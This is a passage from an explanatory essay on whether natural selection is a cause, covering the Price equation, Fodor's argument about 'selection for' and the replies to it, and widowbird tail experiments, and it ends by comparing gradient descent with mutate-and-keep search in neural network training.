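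- Z̄ is the average of Z, and ΔZ̄ is the average among the offspring minus the average among the parents.
- W is the number of offspring a parent has, divided by the average number per parent. It counts actual offspring, so it is not fitness in the sense of expected success.
- Cov(Z, W) is the covariance of the trait with success. For each parent, we multiply the distance of Z from its average by the distance of W from its average, which is always 1. We then average the results. The covariance is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring.
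- ΔZ, without the bar, is the average measurement of one parent's offspring minus the parent's own.
- E<sub>W</sub>(ΔZ) is the average of these differences over all the parents, with each difference multiplied by the parent's W, so that parents with more offspring count for more.

Suppose there are four moths, and the two dark ones also have long antennae. Each moth reproduces alone and leaves exact copies of itself.

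| Moth | Wings | Antennae, Z | Offspring | W | (Z − 11)(W − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark | 12 mm | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | dark | 12 mm | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | pale | 10 mm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | pale | 10 mm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column averages 0.5, which is the covariance. The other term is zero because the offspring are copies, so average antenna length should rise by 0.5 mm. Six of the eight offspring have 12 mm antennae and two have 10 mm antennae, so the new average is 11.5 mm, up 0.5 mm as expected.

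The second term is not always zero. In the earlier case, two dark moths had three offspring, one of them pale, and two pale moths had one pale offspring. If Z is 1 for a dark moth and 0 for a pale one, the covariance is 0.25 and the second term is −0.25, so the proportion of dark moths stays the same.

None of this shows whether long antennae helped any moth. The moths' success may have differed only because long antennae helped them find food, only because birds ate pale moths, or only because the first two moths happened to hatch near better food. The covariance is 0.5 in every case. The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any parents and offspring, whatever caused their success. Godfrey-Smith points out that we can therefore use it without simplifying the real population, which the earlier formula for p′ requires us to do. But we can't always put its result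 back into the equation to calculate the generation after next.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Brandon gives an example in which an inherited difference correlates with reproductive success but doesn't cause it. Two genetic types of a plant grow equally well in the same soil. Their seeds scatter at random over patches of two soils, one full of lead, and more seeds of one type happen to land on the leaded soil. That type produces fewer flowers and seeds, but Brandon says natural selection is not occurring, because the difference in output comes from the soil, not the plants. He classifies the case as a kind of drift. Biologists check for this with "common garden" experiments, in which they grow the different types in conditions as similar as possible.

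So a covariance between a trait and success does not show that the trait caused anything. One way to go further is to build a model that includes the causes. For the moths, it might contain the equation

W = a + bD + cZ,

where D is 1 for a dark moth and 0 for a pale one, and a is a constant. The numbers b and c say how much a moth's success would change if we altered only its colour, or lengthened only its antennae by a millimetre. The covariance of antennae with success then has two parts:

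Cov(Z, W) = b Cov(D, Z) + c Var(Z).

Var(Z), the variance, is the average squared distance of Z from its mean. In the table, Cov(D, Z) is 0.5 and Var(Z) is 1. The covariance between antennae and success is therefore 0.5 whether only colour matters (b = 1, c = 0) or only antennae matter (b = 0, c = 0.5). But the two models predict different covariances for four moths with every combination of the traits (dark and long, dark and short, pale and long, pale and short). Cov(D, Z) is then zero, so this covariance is 0 if only colour matters and 0.5 if only antennae matter.

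*A critical review of the statisticalist debate* (Otsuka 2016) uses causal models of this general kind to argue against the statisticalists. Bourrat finds the argument convincing and reads Otsuka as placing the causes of evolution in individuals, not in the population. Such models show that we need causal assumptions to predict what will happen once traits stop occurring together. A statisticalist could accept this, since b and c describe what colour and antennae do for moths, and statisticalists don't deny that the lives and deaths of individual moths have causes. But accepting it makes it harder to claim that the statistics alone explain why dark moths spread.

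### Changing a population to see what happens

Roberta Millstein argued in 2006 that selection is a causal process in populations. On her account, heritable differences in the ability to survive and reproduce cause differences in reproductive success, and these often change the make-up of the population. One reason to place the process in populations is that an advantage is always an advantage over something, so a moth alone in a wood can't have one. Frédéric Bouchard and Alex Rosenberg also considered selection a causal process, but they argued in 2004 that the fitnesses of individual organisms were the causes and the change in the population was only the effect.

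Reisman and Forber (2004), in *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, offered a test of whether selection and drift are causes. If we can change B by systematically manipulating A, then A is a cause of B. They took this from the philosopher James Woodward, who adds that an intervention on A must not affect B except through A. The published version of their paper similarly requires an "appropriately controlled" manipulation. This matters because moving moths from a clean wood to a sooty one changes the bark, but may also change the temperature, the food and the number of birds.

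Kettlewell's comparison of polluted and unpolluted woods comes close to meeting the condition for selection. Scrubbing half the trunks in a single wood would better isolate the effect of bark colour. If dark moths stopped doing better on the scrubbed trunks, bark colour would be one of the causes of their success.

A statisticalist might reply that scrubbing the trunks changes the bark, and the bark changes which moths the birds eat, but no step in this sequence manipulates selection itself. Perhaps selection is an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the real causes but has no effects of its own, as the noise of an engine accompanies the motion of a train.

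Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober responded to this charge in 2007. They argued that we can't test whether selection has effects of its own by changing the differences in fitness while keeping every fact about each moth, bird and tree the same, then seeing whether the population still evolves in the same way. Such a change is impossible even in principle, because the differences in fitness depend entirely on those facts. Requiring this kind of test would also stop us from saying that heat cooks an egg, since we can't change the temperature of a pan while all its molecules go on moving exactly as before. A fair test changes the temperature, along with whatever movements of molecules make it up, and checks whether the egg cooks differently.

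This reply works only if selection is distinct from the change it causes. If we defined selection as unequal births and deaths, we would be explaining the change in the proportion of dark moths by the events that make up that change. A causalist should say that the cause is the difference in fitness, which exists before any moth breeds. Dark moths on sooty bark have a better chance of surviving the day than pale ones, even before a bird arrives.

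### Twenty founders or four thousand

For drift, Reisman and Forber relied on a fruit fly experiment that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky published in 1957. The flies carried two versions of their third chromosome, AR and PP, in which the genes lie in different orders. Flies inherit these versions much as they inherit two forms of a single gene. The flies descended from crosses between flies from different regions, so their other genes also varied a good deal.

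They founded ten populations with 20 flies each and ten with about 4,000 each. PP started at 50% of the chromosomes in both groups. The small populations soon grew, and from then on all twenty fluctuated between about 1,000 and 4,000 adults. About a year and a half after the start, PP ranged from roughly 20% to 35% in the populations with 4,000 founders and from roughly 16% to 47% in those with 20 founders, a range about twice as wide.

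When the experimenters varied the number of founders, the spread of outcomes changed, so founder number counts as a cause of the spread by Reisman and Forber's test. In this form of drift, called the founder effect, a few founders carry only part of the variation in their source population, and not always a representative part. The experiment shows that outcomes vary more when there are fewer founders, but not that having few founders pushes PP up or down in any one population. To explain what caused a particular population to end at 47%, we would need to know more about that population.

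Drift is a difficult case for other reasons too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, even the question of what drift is has become controversial. In *Can there be stochastic evolutionary causes?* (2007), Forber and Reisman argued that two challenges to treating drift as a cause under their own test both fail.

The experiment also gives good evidence that selection happened, though less directly. PP fell in all twenty populations. If it had been equally likely to rise or fall in each one, the chance of twenty falls would have been about one in a million, so it is hard to believe that drift alone was responsible. But Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky didn't intervene on selection, because they didn't change the relative advantage of the two chromosomes in some populations and leave it alone in others. For an intervention on selection, Reisman and Forber need an experiment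 more like Kettlewell's, which compared two kinds of woodland.

Selection also helped to produce the wider spread, which makes it harder to attribute the spread to drift alone. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky thought the success of AR or PP depended on the other genes a fly carried. Twenty founders bring a small and unrepresentative sample of those genes, so selection favours AR and PP to different degrees in different populations. Chance acts mainly when a population is founded, and selection enlarges the resulting differences over the following generations.

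Bourrat uses this explanation to argue that the founder effect works through individuals. He imagines flies that carry a gene of interest, in form A or B, and a background gene with ten equally common forms, each with a different effect on reproduction. Among 20 founders, ten have A and ten have B. The chance that a given A fly shares its background with at least one B fly is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. With 4,000 founders, the chance is almost 100%. So in the small group, A is more likely to occur with backgrounds that B lacks, and to become more or less common because of them.

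Bourrat argues that this is drift, although it might look like selection on the background gene. For a single copy of A, the other genes in the fly are part of the environment. A copy that happens to share a fly with a harmful gene is in the same position as Brandon's plants on the soil with lead.

Suppose all the founders are identical apart from the gene of interest, their surroundings are uniform, and reproduction involves no chance. Then 20 founders should give the same result as 4,000, but varying the founders' backgrounds would still make a difference. Bourrat predicts that populations with 4,000 founders would depart further from expectation than those with 20 if the founders of the larger populations had more varied backgrounds. He concludes that backgrounds give the better explanation, following Woodward's view that, other things being equal, a causal relationship explains more if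 it holds under a wider range of conditions.

Dobzhansky and Spassky had already done a similar experiment in 1962. They founded ten populations with 20 flies each. Five of the populations descended from a single pair, and five from parents of different geographical origins. The populations that descended from a single pair differed much less from one another in how they evolved, although all ten had the same number of founders.

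This supports Bourrat's claim that backgrounds matter, but not so clearly his claim that the cause lies in individuals. Dobzhansky and Spassky changed how much the founders differed from one another, which is a property of a group of flies and not of any one chromosome's background. Bourrat himself accepts that drift can be a population-level cause if reproduction is genuinely a matter of chance, because ten females would then depart further from expectation than 2,000 even if they were all identical. He concedes something similar for some cases in which a trait's fitness depends on how common it is, as the defectors' does in the prisoner's dilemma.

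### Saying that selection caused it

Suppose a biologist finds that the proportion of dark moths in a population has risen from one in ten to nine in ten. She can say "selection caused this" on any of these views, but what she commits herself to depends on the view. If she is a statisticalist, she should mean that dark moths had a higher expected number of offspring than pale ones, and that the proportion of dark moths rose roughly as predicted from that difference. She can still say that dark wings hid many individual moths from birds, and so that there was selection for dark wings in Sober's sense. But she shouldn't list selection as an additional cause alongside the birds and the bark.

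If she thinks selection is a cause at the level of the population, she can say that the difference in fitness between dark and pale moths changed the proportions of each in the wood. She must then accept that if someone had removed that difference and changed nothing else that affected the moths' success, the dark form would not have spread as it did, except by luck. Scrubbing the soot off the trunks might remove the difference. If she agrees with Bouchard and Rosenberg, she will make a similar claim about the fitnesses of individual moths and treat the change in those proportions as their effect.

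None of these claims requires a chooser. A statisticalist counts offspring the same way whether or not there is a breeder. Somebody has to do the manipulating in Reisman and Forber's test, but that person only discovers what was already true, as in Sober's experiments on hearts. Nobody was trying to help dark moths when soot blackened tree trunks in industrial England.

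## 2007 to 2013: Fodor's argument that "selected for" needs a mind or a law

Statisticalists and their opponents agree that a biologist can say there was selection for dark wings. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind at Rutgers University, argued that the theory of natural selection does not justify this claim. If dark moths always have long antennae as well, something must make it true that there was selection for the wings and not for the antennae. Fodor could think of only two candidates, the intentions of someone who selects or a law about which traits win, and he thought neither existed.

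Fodor presented the argument to general readers in the London Review of Books in October 2007, and to philosophers in *Against Darwinism* (2008). In 2010 he and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded it into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*. Neither was a creationist. They accepted that living things have common ancestors, and doubted only that natural selection explains how living things got their traits.

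### Arches, frogs and hearts

In the essay, Fodor borrowed an example from a 1979 paper by Gould and Lewontin. The arches that hold up the domes of San Marco in Venice leave roughly triangular spaces between them, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. Artists have decorated the spandrels, but we know the arches are there to support the domes, not to make room for the pictures, because that is what the architect intended. Fodor pointed out that if cathedrals grew in the wild, they would still have arches and spandrels together, but no architect's plans would settle which was a by-product of the other.

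Fodor asked the same question about polar bears. Was there selection for being white, or for matching the surroundings? He wrote "Search me," since there was no breeder we could ask.

The 2008 paper takes up an example philosophers were already debating, that of a frog snapping at flies. Suppose that, where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small dark moving things would eat the same meals and leave the same number of young. They would fare differently only in a place full of something like airgun pellets, where a frog that snapped at anything small and dark would go hungry. No frog's ancestors lived in such a place, so it is unclear how their history could favour one description over the other.

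Fodor stated the problem in terms from logic. If frogs eat flies, and the flies in the pond are exactly the small dark moving things, then frogs eat small dark moving things. The sentence stays true whichever description we use. But Bob may think that the morning star is bright without thinking that the evening star is bright, because he may not know that both are the planet Venus. "Bob thinks that" therefore creates an intensional context, in which replacing one description with another of the same thing can make a true sentence false.

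"Selection for" creates one too. Imagine a population in which only some animals have hearts, and the animals that pump blood are the same ones that make a thumping sound. Some generations later, every animal has a heart. Pumping and thumping have both become more common, so there was selection of both. Biologists would say there was selection for pumping blood but not for thumping, even though the two descriptions apply to exactly the same animals.

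The usual examples of intensional contexts involve minds. Bob can believe something about Venus under one name and not under another because he has a way of thinking about it. Fodor suspected that anyone who claims there was selection for pumping and not for thumping is treating natural selection as if it had a mind too.

Fodor came to this suspicion from the philosophy of mind, where some philosophers hold that a thought is about predators because evolution selected the mechanism behind it for detecting predators. He considered this circular because it uses "selected for" to explain why one description of a thought's object is right and another wrong, and "selected for" raises the same problem.

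### A breeder's reasons and a law of size

Sober sets out the book's argument as four premises and a conclusion. Applied to hearts, it goes roughly as follows.

1. If there was selection for pumping blood and not for thumping, then certain counterfactuals are true. For example, if the two traits had not occurred together, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
2. These counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits there is selection for.
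3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.

So it is false that there was selection for pumping blood and not for thumping.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. Sober accepts that natural selection has no mind. He also accepts that the claim about hearts requires some counterfactuals to be true, although he thinks the example needs more careful wording. He could still reject the claim that only a mind or a law could make those counterfactuals true, or the claim that there are no such laws.

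Fodor illustrated how a mind can select for one of two linked traits with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have the most elaborate roots. Granny is selecting for price and not for roots, because she would switch to zinnias with short roots if customers preferred them. Her intentions determine what she would do in cases that never arise. Fodor dismissed writers who credit "Mother Nature" with such intentions, as Dennett did, remarking that nobody proposes a "Granny Gravity" who prefers objects to fall at a certain rate.

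But a breeder's intentions don't determine as much as Fodor supposed. By Sober's definition, the breeder who wanted long antennae and let his dark moths mate was wrong about which trait he was selecting for, and Granny could make the same mistake with her zinnias.

A law could also settle cases that never arise, because it covers possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor thought there were no laws of selection because a trait's value depends too much on circumstances. Being green helps an animal hide if its background is green, unless it also hides the animal from possible mates. Being big is a disadvantage for an animal that has to run away, and being small is a disadvantage if its predators are big. Fodor argued that we therefore have no more reason to say "big animals do better, with exceptions" than "small animals do better, with exceptions". His objection went beyond the exceptions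 themselves, since he thought most laws outside physics have them.

Fodor compared natural selection to getting rich. We can explain how Genghis Khan, Andrew Carnegie and Carnegie's heirs each got rich, but there is no general theory of getting rich. He concluded that biologists who explain a trait by selection are writing history. It may be true that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because rain had made the ground too muddy for a cavalry charge, even though there are no laws about mud and battles. In Fodor's view, though, such histories don't support counterfactuals, so biologists can keep them but must give up "selection for", which he thought very likely doesn't exist.

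### What the holes in a filter can settle

The Waterloo example is a problem for Fodor's own argument. Sober asks why, if the mud could cause Napoleon's defeat without a law about mud, pumping blood couldn't cause animals to leave more young without a law about hearts. Fodor would answer that the claim about hearts requires counterfactuals, but the claim about Waterloo seems to require them too. If the mud caused the defeat, Napoleon would probably have done better on dry ground. Philosophers have found exceptions, such as cases in which a second cause would have produced the same effect if the first had been absent. These exceptions are reasons to state the counterfactual more carefully, but they don't show that causal claims lack counterfactual implications.

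In 2008 Fodor himself described something other than a mind or a law that could determine which trait is selected for. He was discussing Sober's toy, which he misremembered as a filter that lets round red marbles through and stops square marbles of other colours. He agreed that it sorts by shape and not by colour, and thought that the filter's structure makes this true. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, pointed out that this is a third option. If a filter's holes can determine which trait is selected for, a hawk's eyes can too.

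The 2010 book is less clear about the toy. According to Sober, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini first say that the balls' colour has no effect on what the toy does, and a page later that we could equally well describe it as sorting by colour. They also object that what such a device sorts for depends on the user, since a cook sieving flour wants the smallest grains and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest lumps. Sober agrees that somebody has to stipulate whether reaching the bottom counts as winning, but the toy sorts by size either way. In nature no one has to stipulate this, because the theory is about survival and reproduction.

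Many of Fodor's critics gave some version of this answer. Simon Blackburn (2007), in *Letters*, used the example of eyes, which contain proteins called crystallins. Vertebrates with eyes therefore carry slightly more weight than those without, but their advantage comes from sensitivity to light, not from the extra weight. If the weight were the advantage, Blackburn wrote, flatfish might as well have eyes on their undersides, and we might have been blind and carried crystallin in our armpits.

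In *It Got Eaten*, Godfrey-Smith starts with one animal that a predator spots and eats. The animal's skin is a conspicuous colour, and its genes also give an internal organ an unusual colour that nothing ever sees. Its skin colour contributed to its death, but the organ's colour did not. We can establish this from how the animal lived and how the predator hunts, without mentioning evolution. The same can be true of a thousand such animals, and then the better-camouflaged form will spread if its colour is heritable. The organ's colour will also change in the population, but only because offspring inherit the two colours together.

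This also answers an argument in which Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini leave out laws. They say that an actual process of selection can't depend on counterfactuals, because what actually happens can't depend on what merely might have happened. That premise is true, but the process here didn't depend on a counterfactual, because the predator responded to the skin it saw. Godfrey-Smith thinks that we first learn the causes by studying what the traits do, and can then use a counterfactual to summarise what we have learned.

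Sober explains that "selection for" creates an intensional context, even without a mind, because it is a claim about causes. In the toy, the small balls are exactly the green ones, but "the ball fell through because it was small" is true and "the ball fell through because it was green" is false. The toy has no mind. Fodor noticed a real similarity between "selected for" and "believes that", but it doesn't show that the two are intensional for the same reason.

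### When sons outnumber daughters

Sober also argues that there are laws of selection. His example is a model of the sex ratio that the geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In a simple version, some parents produce only sons and others only daughters. Animals mate at random, and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters.

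The reason is that every animal has one father and one mother. Suppose a generation has 60 males and 40 females, who together have 120 young. The males then average two offspring each and the females three, so a parent with four sons can expect eight grandchildren and a parent with four daughters twelve. More generally, if M males and F females have N young, the males average N/M offspring and the females N/F, so the rarer sex always averages more.

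This generalization doesn't refer to any particular species or place, and it supports counterfactuals. If the females had outnumbered the males, there would have been selection for producing sons. It also includes the conditions under which producing daughters is an advantage, so it can hold even though producing daughters isn't always advantageous. Sober points out that the gravitational pull on the Earth likewise depends on the Sun, the Moon and every star, yet nobody infers that there is no law of gravity.

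Sober thinks that Fisher's result, carefully stated, is mathematics. Some philosophers would therefore deny that it is a law, because they think laws must be discoveries about the world. Sober replies that Fodor's argument fails either way. If mathematical models can be laws, there are laws of selection. If they can't, something other than a law or a mind can support the counterfactuals.

Fisher's model meets only part of Fodor's demand. Suppose the parents that produce daughters also have yellow feet. The model implies that having daughters is an advantage, and the reasoning would be the same if the parents' feet were brown. But the model can't rule out that yellow feet help as well, perhaps by attracting mates. A biologist would have to study the animals to find out.

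Fodor also wanted a law about what all cases of selection have in common. Sober agrees that there isn't much to say about what selection for an even sex ratio shares with selection for altruism, but he doesn't think a theory of selection needs a single account of where advantages come from. Physics has separate laws for gravitational and electrical forces, along with general laws about how bodies move under forces of any kind. Similarly, in evolutionary theory, Fisher's model describes one source of an advantage, and the formula for the change in dark moths works for an advantage s from any source.

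### "What follows from the theory"

Ned Block and Philip Kitcher reviewed *What Darwin Got Wrong* in 2010. Like several other critics, they took its argument to imply that scientists can never separate causes from correlations. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini protested that they had never meant this. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, they wrote, you can find out which ingredient did it by drinking the whisky without the ice and then the ice water without the whisky. They accepted that there is a fact about which of two traits causes animals to reproduce more, and in their reply to critics for the paperback edition they called the opposite view "preposterous". But they denied that natural selection, as biologists understand it, can distinguish the trait that causes success from the trait that accompanies it.

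Sober replies that "there was selection for pumping blood" means that pumping blood caused animals to reproduce more. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini ask for a mechanism that leads from this causal fact to selection for pumping, but for Sober they are the same fact, so no mechanism is needed. Godfrey-Smith adds that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, who complain that biologists treat selection as an agent, make a similar mistake. They write as if selection existed apart from the animals' lives and deaths and had to notice which trait was helping.

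Fodor had a better version of the rejoinder, which was about the theory rather than the process. Blackburn, Kitcher and three others wrote to the London Review of Books in January 2008 that white polar bears had sneaked up on seals more easily than brown ones and had left more offspring. Fodor replied that a biologist might well find it obvious that whiteness mattered, but that the question was "what follows from the theory". By that standard, he said, the theory of natural selection leaves open which trait, if any, was selected for in the bears. In a 2010 conversation with Sober, he went further and denied that the book rules out selection for only one of two coextensive traits. He said its thesis was that there can't be a theory about such selection.

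Fodor is right that the theory of natural selection doesn't by itself explain why polar bears are white, but few theories settle particular cases. A doctor can't work out from the germ theory of disease whether cholera or typhoid caused a certain outbreak. She can learn from it what kind of cause to look for and how that cause would produce the illness, but she has to examine the patients and the water to find out which disease it was. Similarly, Sober's definition specifies what has to be true of white fur for there to have been selection for it, and a biologist has to study bears to find out whether it was true.

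### Cutting and gluing widowbird tails

In one reply to his critics, Fodor returned to the peahen. He argued that if every big tail she has ever seen was also colourful, selection can't distinguish her encounters with big tails from her encounters with colourful ones. We can tell them apart because we have minds and can think about tails that are big but dull.

Malte Andersson had already studied it experimentally in another bird, as he described in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* (1982). The male long-tailed widowbird of Kenya is about the size of a sparrow or starling, but in the breeding season he has a black tail about half a metre long. He displays it in slow flights over his territory, where females come to nest. Males with longer tails might attract more females because of the tails, or because these males are older or healthier, or hold better territories.

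Andersson separated tail length from these other traits by altering tails with scissors and glue. He put 36 males into nine groups of four similar birds and randomly assigned the four treatments within each group. He cut one male's tail to about 14 centimetres and glued extra feathers onto another's, lengthening it by about 25 centimetres. The other two males were controls. He left one's tail as it was, and he cut the other's and glued it back at its original length, in case the cutting and gluing had an effect of their own.

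He then counted the new nests in each territory. Before the treatment, the four groups of males had been about equally successful. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails attracted more new nests than the controls or the males with shortened tails. The short-tailed males kept their territories and went on displaying, so the difference wasn't due to their giving up.

Males with shortened tails didn't do clearly worse than the controls, so the experiment is better evidence that extra length helps than that losing length hurts. With nine birds in each condition, a modest harm could easily go unnoticed. Andersson also counted nests over part of one season, not offspring over a lifetime, and a very long tail might make a male easier for predators to catch. But the experiment does show that tail length itself affected how many females nested with a male, independently of other traits that usually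 accompany a long tail.

Andersson chose which tails to lengthen because he wanted to find out what long tails do. The females' preference existed before his experiment, and it would have kept affecting which males bred if he had never run it. Fodor wrote that we can apply such tests because we have minds, while selection can't apply them at all. But selection can favor long tails without any test, as long as females nest where the long-tailed males are.

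The kind of experiment done on widowbirds also works where no animal prefers anything. Someone could shave half the bears in a cold place, for instance, to see whether thick fur helps them survive the winter. Such a case matters because widowbird females compare males, so they have minds of a sort, and one could object that their preference is exactly the kind of thing Fodor said was missing from nature.

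### Lewontin's dark mice

Lewontin reviewed the book in the New York Review of Books in May 2010. Mohan Matthen, one of the statisticalists, wrote on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2010) that the review was perhaps the most sympathetic response by any competent biologist or philosopher of biology. He suggested this was because Fodor had drawn on Gould and Lewontin's criticism of adaptationism, the practice of explaining most traits as adaptations. But Matthen pointed out that Gould and Lewontin rejected adaptationism without rejecting natural selection.

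Lewontin's own examples are mostly warnings about evidence. A species of wild mouse has pale fur on pale ground and dark fur on dark ground, and biologists have explained the dark fur as camouflage against predators. But the gene for dark fur probably does other things as well. Perhaps dark mice are also more fertile or digest their food better. In fruit flies, mutations that change the colour of the adults' eyes usually also make the larvae less likely to survive, although larvae have no eyes. Even in the peppered moth, caterpillars of the dark form survive slightly better than those of the pale form, although the caterpillars aren't black.

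These are good reasons to doubt a story that nobody has tested, but not to think that there is no fact about which effects helped. If the dark moths' caterpillars do survive better, then hiding from birds is only part of the reason the dark form spread, and researchers can measure survival at each stage of life to find out how large a part.

Lewontin also describes a more philosophical problem. Dark fur was an advantage only because the mice were active by day, when predators could see them, so perhaps we should say that there was selection for being dark and not nocturnal. A mouse with a terrifying scream wouldn't have needed dark fur either, so we should add that the mice squeaked quietly. We could keep adding conditions without end, and by this logic the description will eventually include being smaller than Manhattan, as Block and Kitcher had remarked.

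We can end the list because selection requires variants. Every mouse in the population was smaller than Manhattan, so being smaller than Manhattan can't explain why some had more young than others. If no mouse was nocturnal, being active by day can't explain it either. Daytime activity was a condition under which dark fur helped, as oxygen is a condition under which a match starts a fire. Lewontin is right that the missing variants matter to a different question, which is why the species evolved in the direction it did. If nocturnal mice had appeared, it might have evolved in another.

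He suggests that biologists could stop talking about "selection for" and speak only of "selection of" the traits that increase, or they could drop the term "natural selection" and speak of different rates of survival and reproduction. He quotes Wallace's 1866 letter in support.

The second change would do no harm. Godfrey-Smith recommends a similar change to test whether the theory depends on a hidden agent. We can say that animals of one colour had more young because their colour hid them from predators, and that the colour of an internal organ spread because offspring inherited it along with the colour of the skin. This leaves out the word "selection" but keeps the distinction that Fodor questioned. Giving up "selection for" would do more harm, because we would then treat the heart's pumping of blood and its thumping alike. Lewontin attributes this suggestion to Sober, but Sober had argued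 only that some explanations can do without "selection for", and that adding it describes the causes in more detail.

### How fine a distinction?

Causal facts separate pumping from thumping because a heart could do one without the other. Fodor's polar bears are a harder case. The philosopher Tim Lewens, in a letter printed below Blackburn's, proposed dyeing the bears green. If they did just as well, that would be evidence that warm fur had mattered and whiteness had only accompanied it. If they did worse, we wouldn't know whether being white or matching the snow had mattered, because the dye changes both.

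We could separate the effect of whiteness from the effect of matching the background by putting white bears and brown bears on brown ground and seeing which caught more seals. Fodor agreed that such experiments could tell the two apart. Blackburn thought we already knew the answer from hares and ptarmigan that change colour with the seasons, since camouflage helps everywhere and whiteness helps only where it provides camouflage.

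But the bears matched the snow by being white, so whiteness isn't a passenger like thumping. There was selection for whiteness in the Arctic because it made the bears hard to see. Sober's definition of an adaptation includes both the trait and what the trait is for, so whiteness would be an adaptation for matching the snow.

Jerry Coyne and Philip Kitcher wrote to the London Review of Books in November 2007 that biologists don't have to choose between such descriptions. A change in the ancestral bears' DNA altered a protein, which made their fur paler, which hid them from seals, which got them more food. All of these contributed to the bears' success. If the same bears had all happened to be born on a Thursday, that would not have contributed. Coyne and Kitcher considered it a "mug's game" to look for a notion of "selection for" that draws every possible distinction, but thought biologists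 could draw the important ones. Fodor asked how they knew which were important. One answer, from their example, is that a distinction matters when one trait contributed to the bears' success and the other didn't.

Even a causal distinction can be hard to draw in practice. When Andersson lengthened a widowbird's tail, he also increased the area of black feathers visible to females. Perhaps females respond to area and not to length. Someone could test this by making tails wider without making them longer, but those tails would differ from ordinary ones in other ways, which might also need testing.

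There may be no way to test claims about what was selected for in the distant past. Small mammals outlasted large dinosaurs, but it is unclear whether they did so because they were small. Fodor offered one story in which mammals would have won anyway by stealing eggs, and another in which they won only because a meteor changed the climate and they could tolerate a wider range of temperatures, perhaps because they were small. He took the differences between such stories as a sign that there are no laws about size and success, though he admitted that they don't prove it. We should also expect such differences if there is an answer that nobody can now find.

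The frog case is harder than any of these, because more evidence might not help. As far as we know, no population ever contained some frogs that snapped only at flies and others that snapped at anything small, dark and moving. There was one way of snapping, and it helped because it caught flies. If we ask whether there was selection for snapping at flies or for snapping at small dark things, we are asking which description of one trait is right, whereas pumping and thumping are two different traits. The causes of the frogs' success may fit both descriptions equally well.

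Some philosophers want evolution to determine what a frog's brain state represents, and Fodor's argument would leave that unsettled. In 2013, Alex Rosenberg accepted that natural selection leaves the contents of brain states indeterminate, in people as well as frogs. He argued that if Fodor's reasoning is valid, it counts against Fodor's view of the mind, not against Darwin's theory.

That conclusion assumes that only selection can fix what a thought is about, which many philosophers would reject. The conclusion would also undermine Fodor's contrast between breeders and nature. If Rosenberg is right, there is no exact fact about what Granny had in mind when she chose her zinnias, so asking her couldn't settle what she was selecting for.

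## 2019 to 2026: whether gradient descent is a selection process

People who build AI systems often say that training "selects for" a behaviour. When Granny breeds zinnias, she keeps some and throws others away, and birds eat some moths and miss others. Both cases involve several variants with different fates. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes one network, and it is not obvious that there are any variants to select among.

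### One step downhill

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and adds, and a large network has billions of them. They start out mostly random, so the first outputs are useless. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the ones the builders want, and training changes the parameters to reduce it.

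Imagine a network with a single parameter, x, whose loss is x². The best value is 0, and training starts at x = 1, where the loss is 1. The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as x increases. For x² the slope is 2x, which is 2 at the starting point. Gradient descent moves x the other way, by the slope multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step is

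new x = 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8.

The slope at 0.8 is 1.6, so the second step takes x to 0.64. With billions of parameters, the computer calculates a slope for each one, then changes them all together. Each slope measures how the loss changes when only that parameter changes. The computer usually estimates the slopes from a small random batch of training examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

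We could also lower the same loss by trial and error. A mutate-and-keep search adds a random number to x, calculates the loss at the new value, and keeps the change only if the loss has not risen. Four rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Gradient descent: x | Loss | Random change | Candidate x | Candidate's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | +0.07 | 1.07 | 1.14 | rejected |
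| 2 | 0.64 | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.88 | 0.77 | kept |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.26 | +0.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | rejected |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.72 | kept |

The search tried four candidates and rejected two. Gradient descent had no candidates, because the slope determined the next value of x. It also doesn't check whether the loss fell. With a learning rate of 1.1, the first step takes x from 1 to −1.2, where the loss is 1.44, and the second takes it to 1.44, where the loss is 2.07. A mutate-and-keep search would have rejected both moves because each raised the loss.

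### Many small mutations, on average

The two methods are nevertheless closely related. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a search that changes all of a network's parameters at once by small random amounts. It keeps every change that lowers the loss, and keeps a change that raises the loss by Δ with probability e<sup>−βΔ</sup>, where β sets how strict the search is. They proved that if the changes are very small, the parameters move as they would under gradient descent with added random noise. The learning rate is βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a change to one parameter. Physicists had found the same connection in the 1990s for a particle moving under a force.

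The noise disappears only when we average over many separate training runs from the same starting point. For the loss x² again, with σ = 0.001 and β = 10, the matching learning rate is 0.000005, so the average x takes about 22,000 proposed changes to get from 1 to 0.8. By then a typical run is about 0.13 away from that average, and some runs have a higher loss than they started with.

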